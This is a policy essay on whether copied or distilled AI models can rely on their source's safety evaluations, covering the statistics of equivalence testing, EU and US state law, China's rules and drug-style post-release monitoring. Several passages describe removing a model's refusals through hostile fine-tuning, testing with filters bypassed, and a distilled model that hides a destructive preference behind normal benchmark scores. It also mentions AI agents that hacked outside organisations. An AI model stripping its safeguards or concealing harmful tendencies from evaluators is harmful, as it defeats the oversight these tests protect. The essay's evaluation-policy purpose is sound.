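Safeguard tests can use fewer requests if both models rarely give harmful help. If each did so for 2% of requests, a test with a margin of 2 percentage points would need about 265 requests per model. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 used 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. A model that refused all 30 could still comply with up to 9.5% of such requests.

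All these figures are approximate because they treat the tasks as independent and the two models' results as unrelated. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that two models tested on the same material give related results. A task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so comparing the models task by task can reduce the number of tasks needed. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the test would need half as many. Similarity among the tasks increases the number needed. ExploitBench's 41 flaws are all in the same JavaScript engine, so they reveal less about a model's general hacking ability than 41 flaws in unrelated programs would.

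The copy would also have to pass for every kind of danger. If an equivalent copy had an 80% chance of passing for each of four unrelated kinds, it would have a 41% chance of passing for all four.

The capability test needs few tasks only when the result is obvious. K3 scored so far below the average of the leading American models on ExploitBench that 41 tasks would have been enough for it to pass the test against a source at that level. It would probably then have failed on safeguards, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

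### Why matching scores are not enough

A generic drug generally has the same active ingredient as the original, so matching blood levels usually mean matching effects, but a model has no single ingredient to measure. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, criticises the common assumption that a student model that matches its teacher's score has kept the abilities behind it. A student can match its teacher on the main test and still differ in other properties, such as which requests it refuses. Wang cites a study of distilled programming models that found behavioral discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher, which ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

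A starker example is the student model, described earlier, that Dang and colleagues trained to prefer deleting things. It scored 65.7% on the MMLU exam, compared with 68.4% for the original model, and did slightly better than the original on school mathematics. These scores did not reveal its destructive habit.

A match in one area is also weak evidence of a match in another, as the gap between K3's general and hacking scores showed. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. Even within hacking, it found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on short tasks, but on long attacks it matched only models released nearly seven months before it. A copier would therefore have to show equivalence separately for each skill.

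Careless elicitation lowers the copy's score and makes it more likely to pass, so the company running the test would benefit from doing it badly. The source's score, by contrast, would come from a developer that had tried hard to find the most its model could do. Drug tests largely avoid this problem because careless measurement in a bioequivalence study widens the confidence interval and makes the product more likely to fail.

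The same model can get different safety results in a different set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compares models' results on safety benchmarks when they run inside different scaffolds, the surrounding software that breaks up a task and passes it to the model. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence within the 2-point margin. On a benchmark of social bias, two of the three scaffolds shifted the results by about 8 points. Results for a source and a copy are therefore hard to compare unless the same testers run both models in the same way.

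A tablet also changes little after it leaves the factory, whereas customers often train a model further. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports an experiment on models with 1.7 billion weights. One student model learned safe behavior from text that its teacher had written, much as a copied model would. Attacks on it succeeded 0.31% of the time at first, about as rarely as for the best method tested, but 15.47% of the time after further fine-tuning. The student could have passed an equivalence test on the day of release without the test revealing how fragile its safety was.

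### Comparing a copy with a source its maker can't examine

The FDA has the original company's trial data and can apply its finding about the original drug to a generic. A company that copies a closed model without permission cannot see the source model's internal safety file, and there may be no regulator that has it. Published evaluation reports help, but they generally give summary results rather than the tasks, transcripts and elicitation methods needed to repeat a test.

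The copier can't easily produce the missing evidence either. A generic drug maker can buy the reference drug and give it to volunteers, but a copier can buy access to the source model only with its filters on, and those filters block many of the answers a capability test needs. UK AISI and CAISI could measure the American models' full hacking ability only because they ran their tests with the system-level safeguards disabled. A fair comparison would therefore need the source's developer to cooperate, perhaps by letting a government institute test both models.

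The shorter route would also require a company to name the model it copied, as an applicant for a generic drug does, and perhaps to admit that it broke that model's terms of service. If the company copied several models and could choose which to compare its own with, it would do best to choose the most dangerous one for capability and the least protected one for safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to require the same source for both comparisons.

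These problems are much smaller for a licensed copy, whose maker could negotiate for the source's test results and for access to an unfiltered version. Mougan and colleagues say that when regulators weigh the burden of an evaluation, they should consider how far the developer caused its own constraints. A company that copied a model in secret would therefore have a weak case for complaining about the cost of testing.

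### Whether biosimilars are a closer model

Makers of biosimilars have to supply more of their own evidence than makers of generic drugs do, and the biosimilar approach seems to fit copied models better. For example, they assess immune reactions because their manufacturing process could cause them. A copier's data and training can likewise introduce dangers that the source model did not have.

But the FDA's recent proposals to drop some patient studies rely on laboratory methods that may detect important differences better than a clinical trial can. AI testers have no comparable methods. They can't reliably predict from a model's weights how it will behave under attack, and a copier doesn't have the source's weights to compare.

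Under its proposals, FDA would still expect more evidence where blood levels are uninformative, for example when doctors inject a drug into the eye. Help with biological weapons may be a similar case for AI, because a written test score is only indirect evidence of success in the laboratory. In the Amazon study, experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as good as an expert's, yet the study confirmed material help in only one of the four areas.

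Under the biosimilar approach, a copied model would therefore still need most of the evaluation. Comparing it with the source could help evaluators decide what to test first and how intensively, but it couldn't replace the tests.

### What a copy's maker should test

A copy's own evaluation can be shorter than the source's. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, easy tests that are informative when a model fails them. For hacking, they suggest HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the lines of code that contain a planted flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. If the model succeeds, testers can move to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, and then to CyberGym, which has more varied flaws but costs more to run. Testing of a weak copy could therefore end early because of its own results, without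 proof that it resembles the source.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, also proposes testing in stages, but warns that modest general ability doesn't guarantee low risk. He would give a model detailed safety tests if it passed a capability threshold or its maker intended it for high-risk work. For a copy, a regulator could reasonably also require these tests if there were evidence that the source had reached a dangerous level in some area.

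The table sets out what the evidence so far suggests each kind of copy should have to show.

| Evidence | Copy available only through its maker's service | Copy with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Tests with filters off and refusals bypassed | The same tests, repeated after training the model to do harm |
| Safeguards | Attempts to break through the whole system | Time and money needed to remove the trained refusals |
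| Disposition | Ambiguous tasks where the model could cause damage | The same |
| Source's test results | Guide to what to test, and possible evidence of danger | The same |

The disposition tests follow Dang and colleagues' recommendation that developers test both teacher and student in ambiguous situations instead of only inspecting the training data. A copier may be unable to test a closed teacher thoroughly, but it can always test its own model.

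Wang proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" with every distilled model. It would state how people will use the model, which of the teacher's properties matter for that use, which ones the student lost, and why the loss is acceptable. For a copied model, the lost properties would include the source's filters and monitoring. The maker would have to replace them or explain how the model could be safe without them.

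### Testing the bare model

For an open-weight copy, the important question is what a capable attacker could turn it into. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue for tests in which evaluators tamper with the model, because users can do the same and the developer can't recall downloaded weights.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows how to test what a model can do once its safeguards are removed. Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it to be as good as possible at either biology, with web browsing, or hacking. On one set of written biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat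 the human experts. The modified version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported this kind of hostile fine-tuning before release. These tests may matter more as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* describes experiments on models with half a billion to 405 billion weights, in which larger models showed a wider gap in dangerous capability between the intact model and a version without safeguards.

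The most detailed guidance for such releases is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written by Z.ai, a company accused of copying, and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. It recommends judging a model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of its weights, and setting lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Asking what an ordinary user could do isn't enough, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

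Under the framework, a developer should publish the weights freely only if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes the refusals or trains the model to do harm. If the risk is tolerable only with further protection, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict access. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes that access should depend on demonstrated safety. Z.ai and Concordia AI cite GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice, though Z.ai eventually published the weights.

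Under the framework, developers should also repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, later training, tools or release method. The framework explicitly warns against relying on earlier safety assessments. A copy differs from its source in most of these respects, so by Z.ai's own standard the source's assessment would be a poor substitute for a new one.

No evaluation can prove that a model is safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the researcher David Krueger's remark that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang wants developers to specify in advance which attackers they are considering, including their skills, money and time. This would at least show which attackers a reassuring result covers. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators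 can't try every way of modifying a model, and that thousands of steps of hostile training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### If the ability is already available

Critics of extra testing can reply that a copy adds little risk if people can already get the same ability elsewhere. This argument is about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond that from existing models and other technologies. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus for judging the openness of AI models by their marginal risk. The principle is sensible, since blocking one model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one.

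But when the source is closed, people can use its abilities only through its safeguards. In the made-up example above, the source could complete half the dangerous tasks, but only 1% of attempts got past its safeguards and succeeded. The 1% is the right baseline for judging what the copy adds. If attackers could easily get around the source's safeguards, the baseline would be higher and the objection stronger, so testers need to measure how well those safeguards work.

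OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss shows how much a comparison depends on its baseline. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse harmful requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of o3 through jailbreaks. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher on one biology test and lower on the others. The result suggests that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, but the baseline assumes that o3's safeguards did not work at all. Compared with the version of o3 available to the public, gpt-oss would have added more risk.

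OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, which is a fairer baseline because attackers could download those too. In outside tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. It had not given the other models the same hostile training, so it may have overstated the difference.

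The objection is therefore strongest when an equally capable open-weight model already exists. Even then, the copy's maker has to measure both models' abilities, which is a large part of the evaluation it hoped to avoid. Zhang adds that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which people often struggle to agree on.

A moving baseline can also hide a large increase in risk. If regulators allowed each new open-weight model to be 5 points more capable than the last, five releases could add 25 points without any failing the test. Z.ai and Concordia AI therefore advise developers to review the cumulative change periodically. They also suggest lighter checks for models well below the frontier of closed models. That makes sense only if something other than closed models' safeguards is keeping the ability from attackers.

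UK AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the most capable closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. An open-weight copy can shorten that time even if the ability would have spread eventually. In July 2026 UK AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

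## Which laws already require copied models to be tested

The European Union lets an AI developer do less testing on a new model if it is no riskier than an earlier one. This is the closest existing equivalent to the abbreviated route for generic drugs, although it mainly suits companies comparing two of their own models. Whether a copy needs testing at all depends on how the law classifies it. The EU and the American states rely heavily on how much computing went into training, and a developer who copies another model may reach the same ability with less computing.

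### The EU's "similarly safe" rule

The rule is in Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, while others must do so another way. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models).

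A developer applies the rule separately to each of the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A model could qualify for the shorter route on manipulation and still need the full process for cyberattacks.

The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three requirements:

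1. Its developer has completed the full risk assessment and found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out is excused from this.
2. The company relying on it has "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

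The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
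3. No known difference in the two models' abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there is no other good reason to think it is greater.

A copy that matched its source on every benchmark but had no filters would fail the last condition, because the missing filters are a known difference in safeguards.

The benchmark condition is also strict as written. Kimi K3 might fail it against Claude Fable 5 because K3 scores slightly higher on web research, even though it is weak at writing exploits. But the Code doesn't define a negligible margin. If the margin were 2 points, each model would need to attempt more than 3,000 tasks under the earlier assumptions, too many for a quick benchmark. Under the Code, developers are instead to allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", whose width they choose.

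A model that qualifies no longer needs an evaluation by independent outside experts for that risk. The exemption is valuable because, under the Code, outside evaluators should otherwise get adequate time and deep access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The developer must still do its own evaluations, identify the model's risks and run the comparison benchmarks.

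The reference model can later lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it was more dangerous than its developer believed. The company relying on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete every part of the process it skipped. The rule does not require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. Six months is a long time in this industry; Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and had replaced it with the much more capable GLM-5.3 by September.

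### Why a copier can rarely use a rival's closed model

The visibility requirement excludes most unlicensed copies. The Code assumes that a company has enough visibility into a model if it developed the model itself or has all the information it would need for the full risk assessment, including the weights. Someone who copied Claude or GPT through an ordinary customer account has neither the weights nor most of the other information.

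The Code's wording doesn't strictly require access to the weights, so a company could try to show sufficient visibility in another way. A company that copied a model would find that hard, because it has never examined the source model without its filters. The Code also requires a wider safety margin when information about the reference model is missing.

American drug law avoids this problem because FDA holds the original drug's trial data. The AI Office similarly receives a report on each systemic-risk model a signatory assesses, but the Code doesn't let a copier rely on a report that only the AI Office has read. The EU could change that, but it would then be using one company's confidential safety work to help a competitor. Congress accepted this for drugs only after giving the original makers extra years without competition.

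A licensed copy is more likely to qualify, because the source model's owner could agree to share the weights and test results. So is a copy of an open-weight model. DeepSeek's R1 came out before the Code, so it could meet the first requirement without being assessed under the Code. The copier would still need information that the weights alone don't reveal, and evidence that R1 posed an unacceptable risk would disqualify it as a reference. Still, the rule is weak here because it lets a model become a reference based on its age.

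The rule works best when a company distils its own large model into a smaller one, since it has full visibility into both.

### When the AI Act covers a copy

The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover any testing the provider did, but at this lower level the Act doesn't require an evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

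Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A copied model can fall into this category in three ways.

The simplest criterion is the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will.

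The Act also covers any model whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, however little computing its training took, and the duties begin as soon as the model reaches that level. This rule seems well suited to successful copies. But under the guidelines, only the computing thresholds trigger the duty to notify. A company could therefore use little computing to train a copy as capable as the best models, and owe every safety duty in the Act without having to tell the Commission that the model exists.

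Third, the Commission can designate a model if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider, which may be too late for an open-weight copy that people have already downloaded.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" creates another gap. Under the guidelines, this level rises as models improve. A copy that stays six months behind the best models may never match them, even if it can do everything that made last year's best models dangerous. GLM-5.2, for example, was about four months behind in hacking ability and had weak safeguards. The Commission could still choose to designate such a model because of its impact.

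A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can use the same comparison to argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It might cite poor benchmark scores, such as K3's results on ExploitBench. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission still considers a dangerous model dangerous when good filters reduce the risk. That approach is sensible for copies, especially open-weight ones.

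Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the duty to test it. Providers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a European representative. These exemptions don't apply to systemic-risk models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, says that advanced Chinese models with 70 billion or more weights must meet the full systemic-risk duties whether or not they are open. It is right that openness doesn't remove those duties, but the guidelines contain no such size threshold.

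The Act also applies to foreign companies. Uploading a model to a public site from which Europeans can download it counts as putting it on the EU market. If a developer clearly excludes Europe but another company builds the model into a product for European customers, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties, including testing a model it did not train.

### How the Commission counts a copy's computing

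An annex to the guidelines sets out what a developer must include when checking a model against the 10²⁵ threshold. The table applies these requirements to a copied model.

| Computing used for | Counts towards the copy's total? |
|---|---|
| Training the copy's own weights | Yes |
| Training an existing model whose weights the copy started from | Yes |
| Generating training answers that are not public, including those later discarded | Yes |
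| Generating training answers that are public | No |
| Training the source model | No |
| Training a separate model to score the copy's answers | No |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | No |

The guidelines don't specifically discuss answers taken from a rival's model. But the rule on private training answers isn't limited to computing on the developer's own machines, so the natural reading is that a copier must include the rival's computing. The copier would have to estimate this because it doesn't know the size of a closed model, and the guidelines allow a 30% error.

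A made-up example shows how little this adds. Suppose that a copier collects 150 million exchanges, roughly the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with an average length of 5,000 tokens. Suppose also that the source uses 200 billion weights to process each token. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so generating the answers takes

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (7.5 × 10¹¹) = 3 × 10²³ operations,

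or 3% of the threshold. For training, the Commission suggests the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. If the copy has 30 billion weights and trains on 30 trillion tokens, C is 5.4 × 10²⁴. The total is 5.7 × 10²⁴, a little over half of the threshold. The source's own training might have taken ten or twenty times as much, but none of that counts.

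The guidelines treat a company's distillation of its own model differently. They count all of a provider's development after the first large training run as part of the same model's life, and they mention distillation as one reason why the boundaries between models are hard to draw. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from did. If Anthropic distils its own systemic-risk model, the smaller version therefore probably keeps that status. A competitor's copy, distilled from the same model's answers, has no such link to the source and starts with no status, even though it is more likely to lack filters and monitoring.

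Many copiers start with someone else's open-weight model and train it further on answers from the model they are copying. They normally become the provider of the resulting model only if this further training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the open-weight model. The Shanghai researchers who used 10,750 examples from OpenAI's models would have been far below that threshold. The one-third figure is only a guide to whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For distillation, computing is a poor measure of those effects. Budathoki and colleagues more than tripled a small model's compliance with harmful requests by distilling it on harmless instructions, which takes little computing compared with the model's original training.

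### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the changes postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems and ban apps that create fake nude images. The summary lists no change to the thresholds for general-purpose models. The AI Act requires the European Commission to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes this necessary, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

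The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Anyone can now complain to the AI Office, so a company that believes a rival has released an untested copy of its model could report it. The duties already apply to recent models such as K3 and GLM-5.3, but providers of models released before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

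The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The first publicly reported investigation concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies make source models, and how the Commission would classify an alleged copy remains untested.

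It also has few people to look for copies that nobody has notified it about. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

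### New York's lost distillation clause

New York came close to explicitly regulating copied models. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The second covered any model distilled from one of these, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so it could have covered a company that trained a model on answers collected from a rival's model through an ordinary account.

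Commentators disagree about whether this clause is still law. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* presents it as part of the Act. A National Law Review article advised that the Act would cover companies that had distilled models such as GPT-4 or Claude and had revenue over $500 million. That advice combines the old clause with a revenue threshold from a later amendment.

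The New York State Legislature's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the whole of the 2025 article, including its clause on distillation. The new text defines a frontier model only as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and doesn't mention distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

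The amendment weakened other duties too, as the table shows.

| | As passed in 2025 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
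| Test results | Keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent ban |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

Even the original clause would have left out many copiers. The main duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so a company making copies for $5 million each would have had to make about twenty before those duties applied. The copy also had to be smaller than its source, and a copier can't easily find out the size of a closed model.

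The amended Act covers a copy only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the computing used to train any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or otherwise modified, so starting from someone else's large open-weight model could bring a copy within the law. It doesn't include the computing used to train a model whose answers the developer only collected. A frontier-model developer with revenue below $500 million must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, but doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk assessments.

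### California, Illinois and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Wiley. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise the assessments when they release a frontier model. California and New York mostly require developers to set out their own plans and follow them, and neither state prescribes a particular test for dangerous capabilities.

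Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit could reveal that a company didn't run the tests it promised, but the requirement doesn't apply to copied models whose makers the law doesn't cover.

The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill and imposes no duties. Wiley notes that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's preference for comprehensive federal legislation over separate state rules, so the state requirements may not last.

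### What compute thresholds miss

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already too high to identify the most capable models, including those that copiers want to imitate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that outside estimates of the computing used to train these models have typically been too high.

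If New York's method of counting gives similar totals, most of the 2026 Claude models would fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic could still have duties as a company because of any model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish a risk summary for each model below it. The original distillation clause would also have excluded copies of most 2026 Claude models, however much the copies cost, because it covered only copies of models that had themselves taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

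The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

operations after t years, which falls below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after about 15 months. That is the saving available to a developer who copies nobody. Kaplan's statement doesn't reveal how many Claude models are below 10²⁵, so the EU's lower threshold may still cover most of them.

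The experts who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter worry about the opposite error, that the threshold will cover too many models. They expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them far less capable than the leading models. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but it would also exempt capable models trained more efficiently. No single threshold would avoid both errors, because the relationship between computing and ability keeps changing.

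Compute thresholds have advantages because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts and can calculate the figure without running safety tests. Under a rule based on dangerous capabilities, nobody knows whether a model needs testing until someone has tested it.

One remedy would be for the Commission to presume that a model trained in substantial part on a systemic-risk model's answers is also a systemic-risk model. It already makes this presumption when a company modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become the provider of the modified version. A minimum amount of data or spending would exclude small efforts, such as a student project with a few thousand examples. The maker of a weak copy could rebut the presumption with test results. But regulators would first have to know that the model was a copy, and a company that copied in secret has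 an incentive not to tell them.

A better trigger would be a cheap screening test for every widely released general-purpose model, whatever its origin and training cost. The staged hacking tests that Mougan and colleagues recommend could serve this purpose. Screening every such model would avoid the circularity and the need to prove distillation. Many harmless models would be tested too, but the burden would be small and far less than that of a full evaluation.

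### What China requires before release

China's rules matter most for the alleged copies, since their makers are based there. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) refers to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are among the strongest at hacking. China does have a checkpoint before release, as the title suggests, but its main rules were not designed to stop a model with strong hacking abilities.

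The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies do both before launch. The duty depends on the service and its audience, with no computing threshold, so a copy trained with little computing power needs the same assessment as any other model. This makes China's rule better suited to copies than the American ones.

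China's assessment mostly concerns content. In February 2024 a standards committee, TC260, published requirements that list 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

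These tests cover what a model says when asked directly, not how well it could break into a network after someone has removed its refusals. CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English fits a system aimed at domestic content. The 2023 measures also exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China, so a company that only published a model's weights, or served only foreign customers, might not need the assessment. Z.ai's voluntary framework comes much closer to requiring a dangerous-capability evaluation than the 2023 measures do.

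Chinese developers may also find it hard to satisfy both European and Chinese rules. Huxiu reports that no Chinese large-model company had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, although about 190 organisations had. It warns that companies seeking to expand in Europe could run into Chinese restrictions on sending frontier model weights abroad. These restrictions could also make it harder for the AI Office to examine a Chinese model that isn't already available for download.

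## Monitoring harm after release

Some harms appear only after many people have used a product. In a trial of 1,000 patients, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting and analysing reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance. AI developers have a similar problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI systems may fail in real use in ways not anticipated in pre-release testing.

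### From a complaint to a withdrawn drug

In the United States, the process usually starts when a patient or doctor suspects that a drug has caused harm and tells FDA or the manufacturer. Patients and doctors can choose whether to report, but the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a manufacturer to tell FDA about a serious and unexpected harm within 15 calendar days of learning of it, even if the harm happened abroad.

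A harm is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, leads to a hospital stay or causes a lasting disability. It is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. If the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue counts as unexpected because it is more severe. The manufacturer generally has to report a harm even if it doubts that the drug caused it, and it can report without admitting that the drug did. It sends less urgent reports every quarter for the first three years after approval, and then once a year. FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the manufacturer fails to keep records and report.

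Makers of generics have the same duties to report and keep records, under the rule in FindLaw's *§ 21.314.98 Postmarketing reports*. They can rely on the original company's trials but must monitor their own products. Companies that only pack or distribute a drug under their own name must also report serious, unexpected harms. To avoid duplicates, they can instead send every serious report to the manufacturer within five days.

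In March 2026, FDA launched a single database for adverse-event reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace several older ones. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says the agency typically receives 6 million reports a year and will now publish them in real time instead of quarterly. It is unclear how FDA will check whether the reports are credible.

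Analysts search the pooled reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a drug may be causing a particular harm. If further investigation supports a signal, the manufacturer may have to change the label or stop selling the drug. The rule counts a drug's failure to work as a harm, so complaints about Budeprion XL, the generic antidepressant, belonged in this system. Some of them reached FDA through The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, which passed on reports from readers that the generic did not work like the original.

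### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts can't simply look for the drug with the most reports of a harm, because it may just be the most widely used. A common alternative is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event with the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the event, and b is the number that don't. The corresponding counts for all other drugs are c and d.

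Suppose that 12 of 300 reports about a drug mention seizures, compared with 200 of 50,000 reports about all other drugs. The shares are 4% and 0.4%, so the ratio is 10. If the share had been the same as for other drugs, about one of the 300 reports would have mentioned seizures.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The seizure example easily meets all three, with a chi-squared value above 80. When Evans and colleagues applied the criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, they found 481 signals over three years. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and the remaining 17%, roughly 80 signals, needed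 further investigation.

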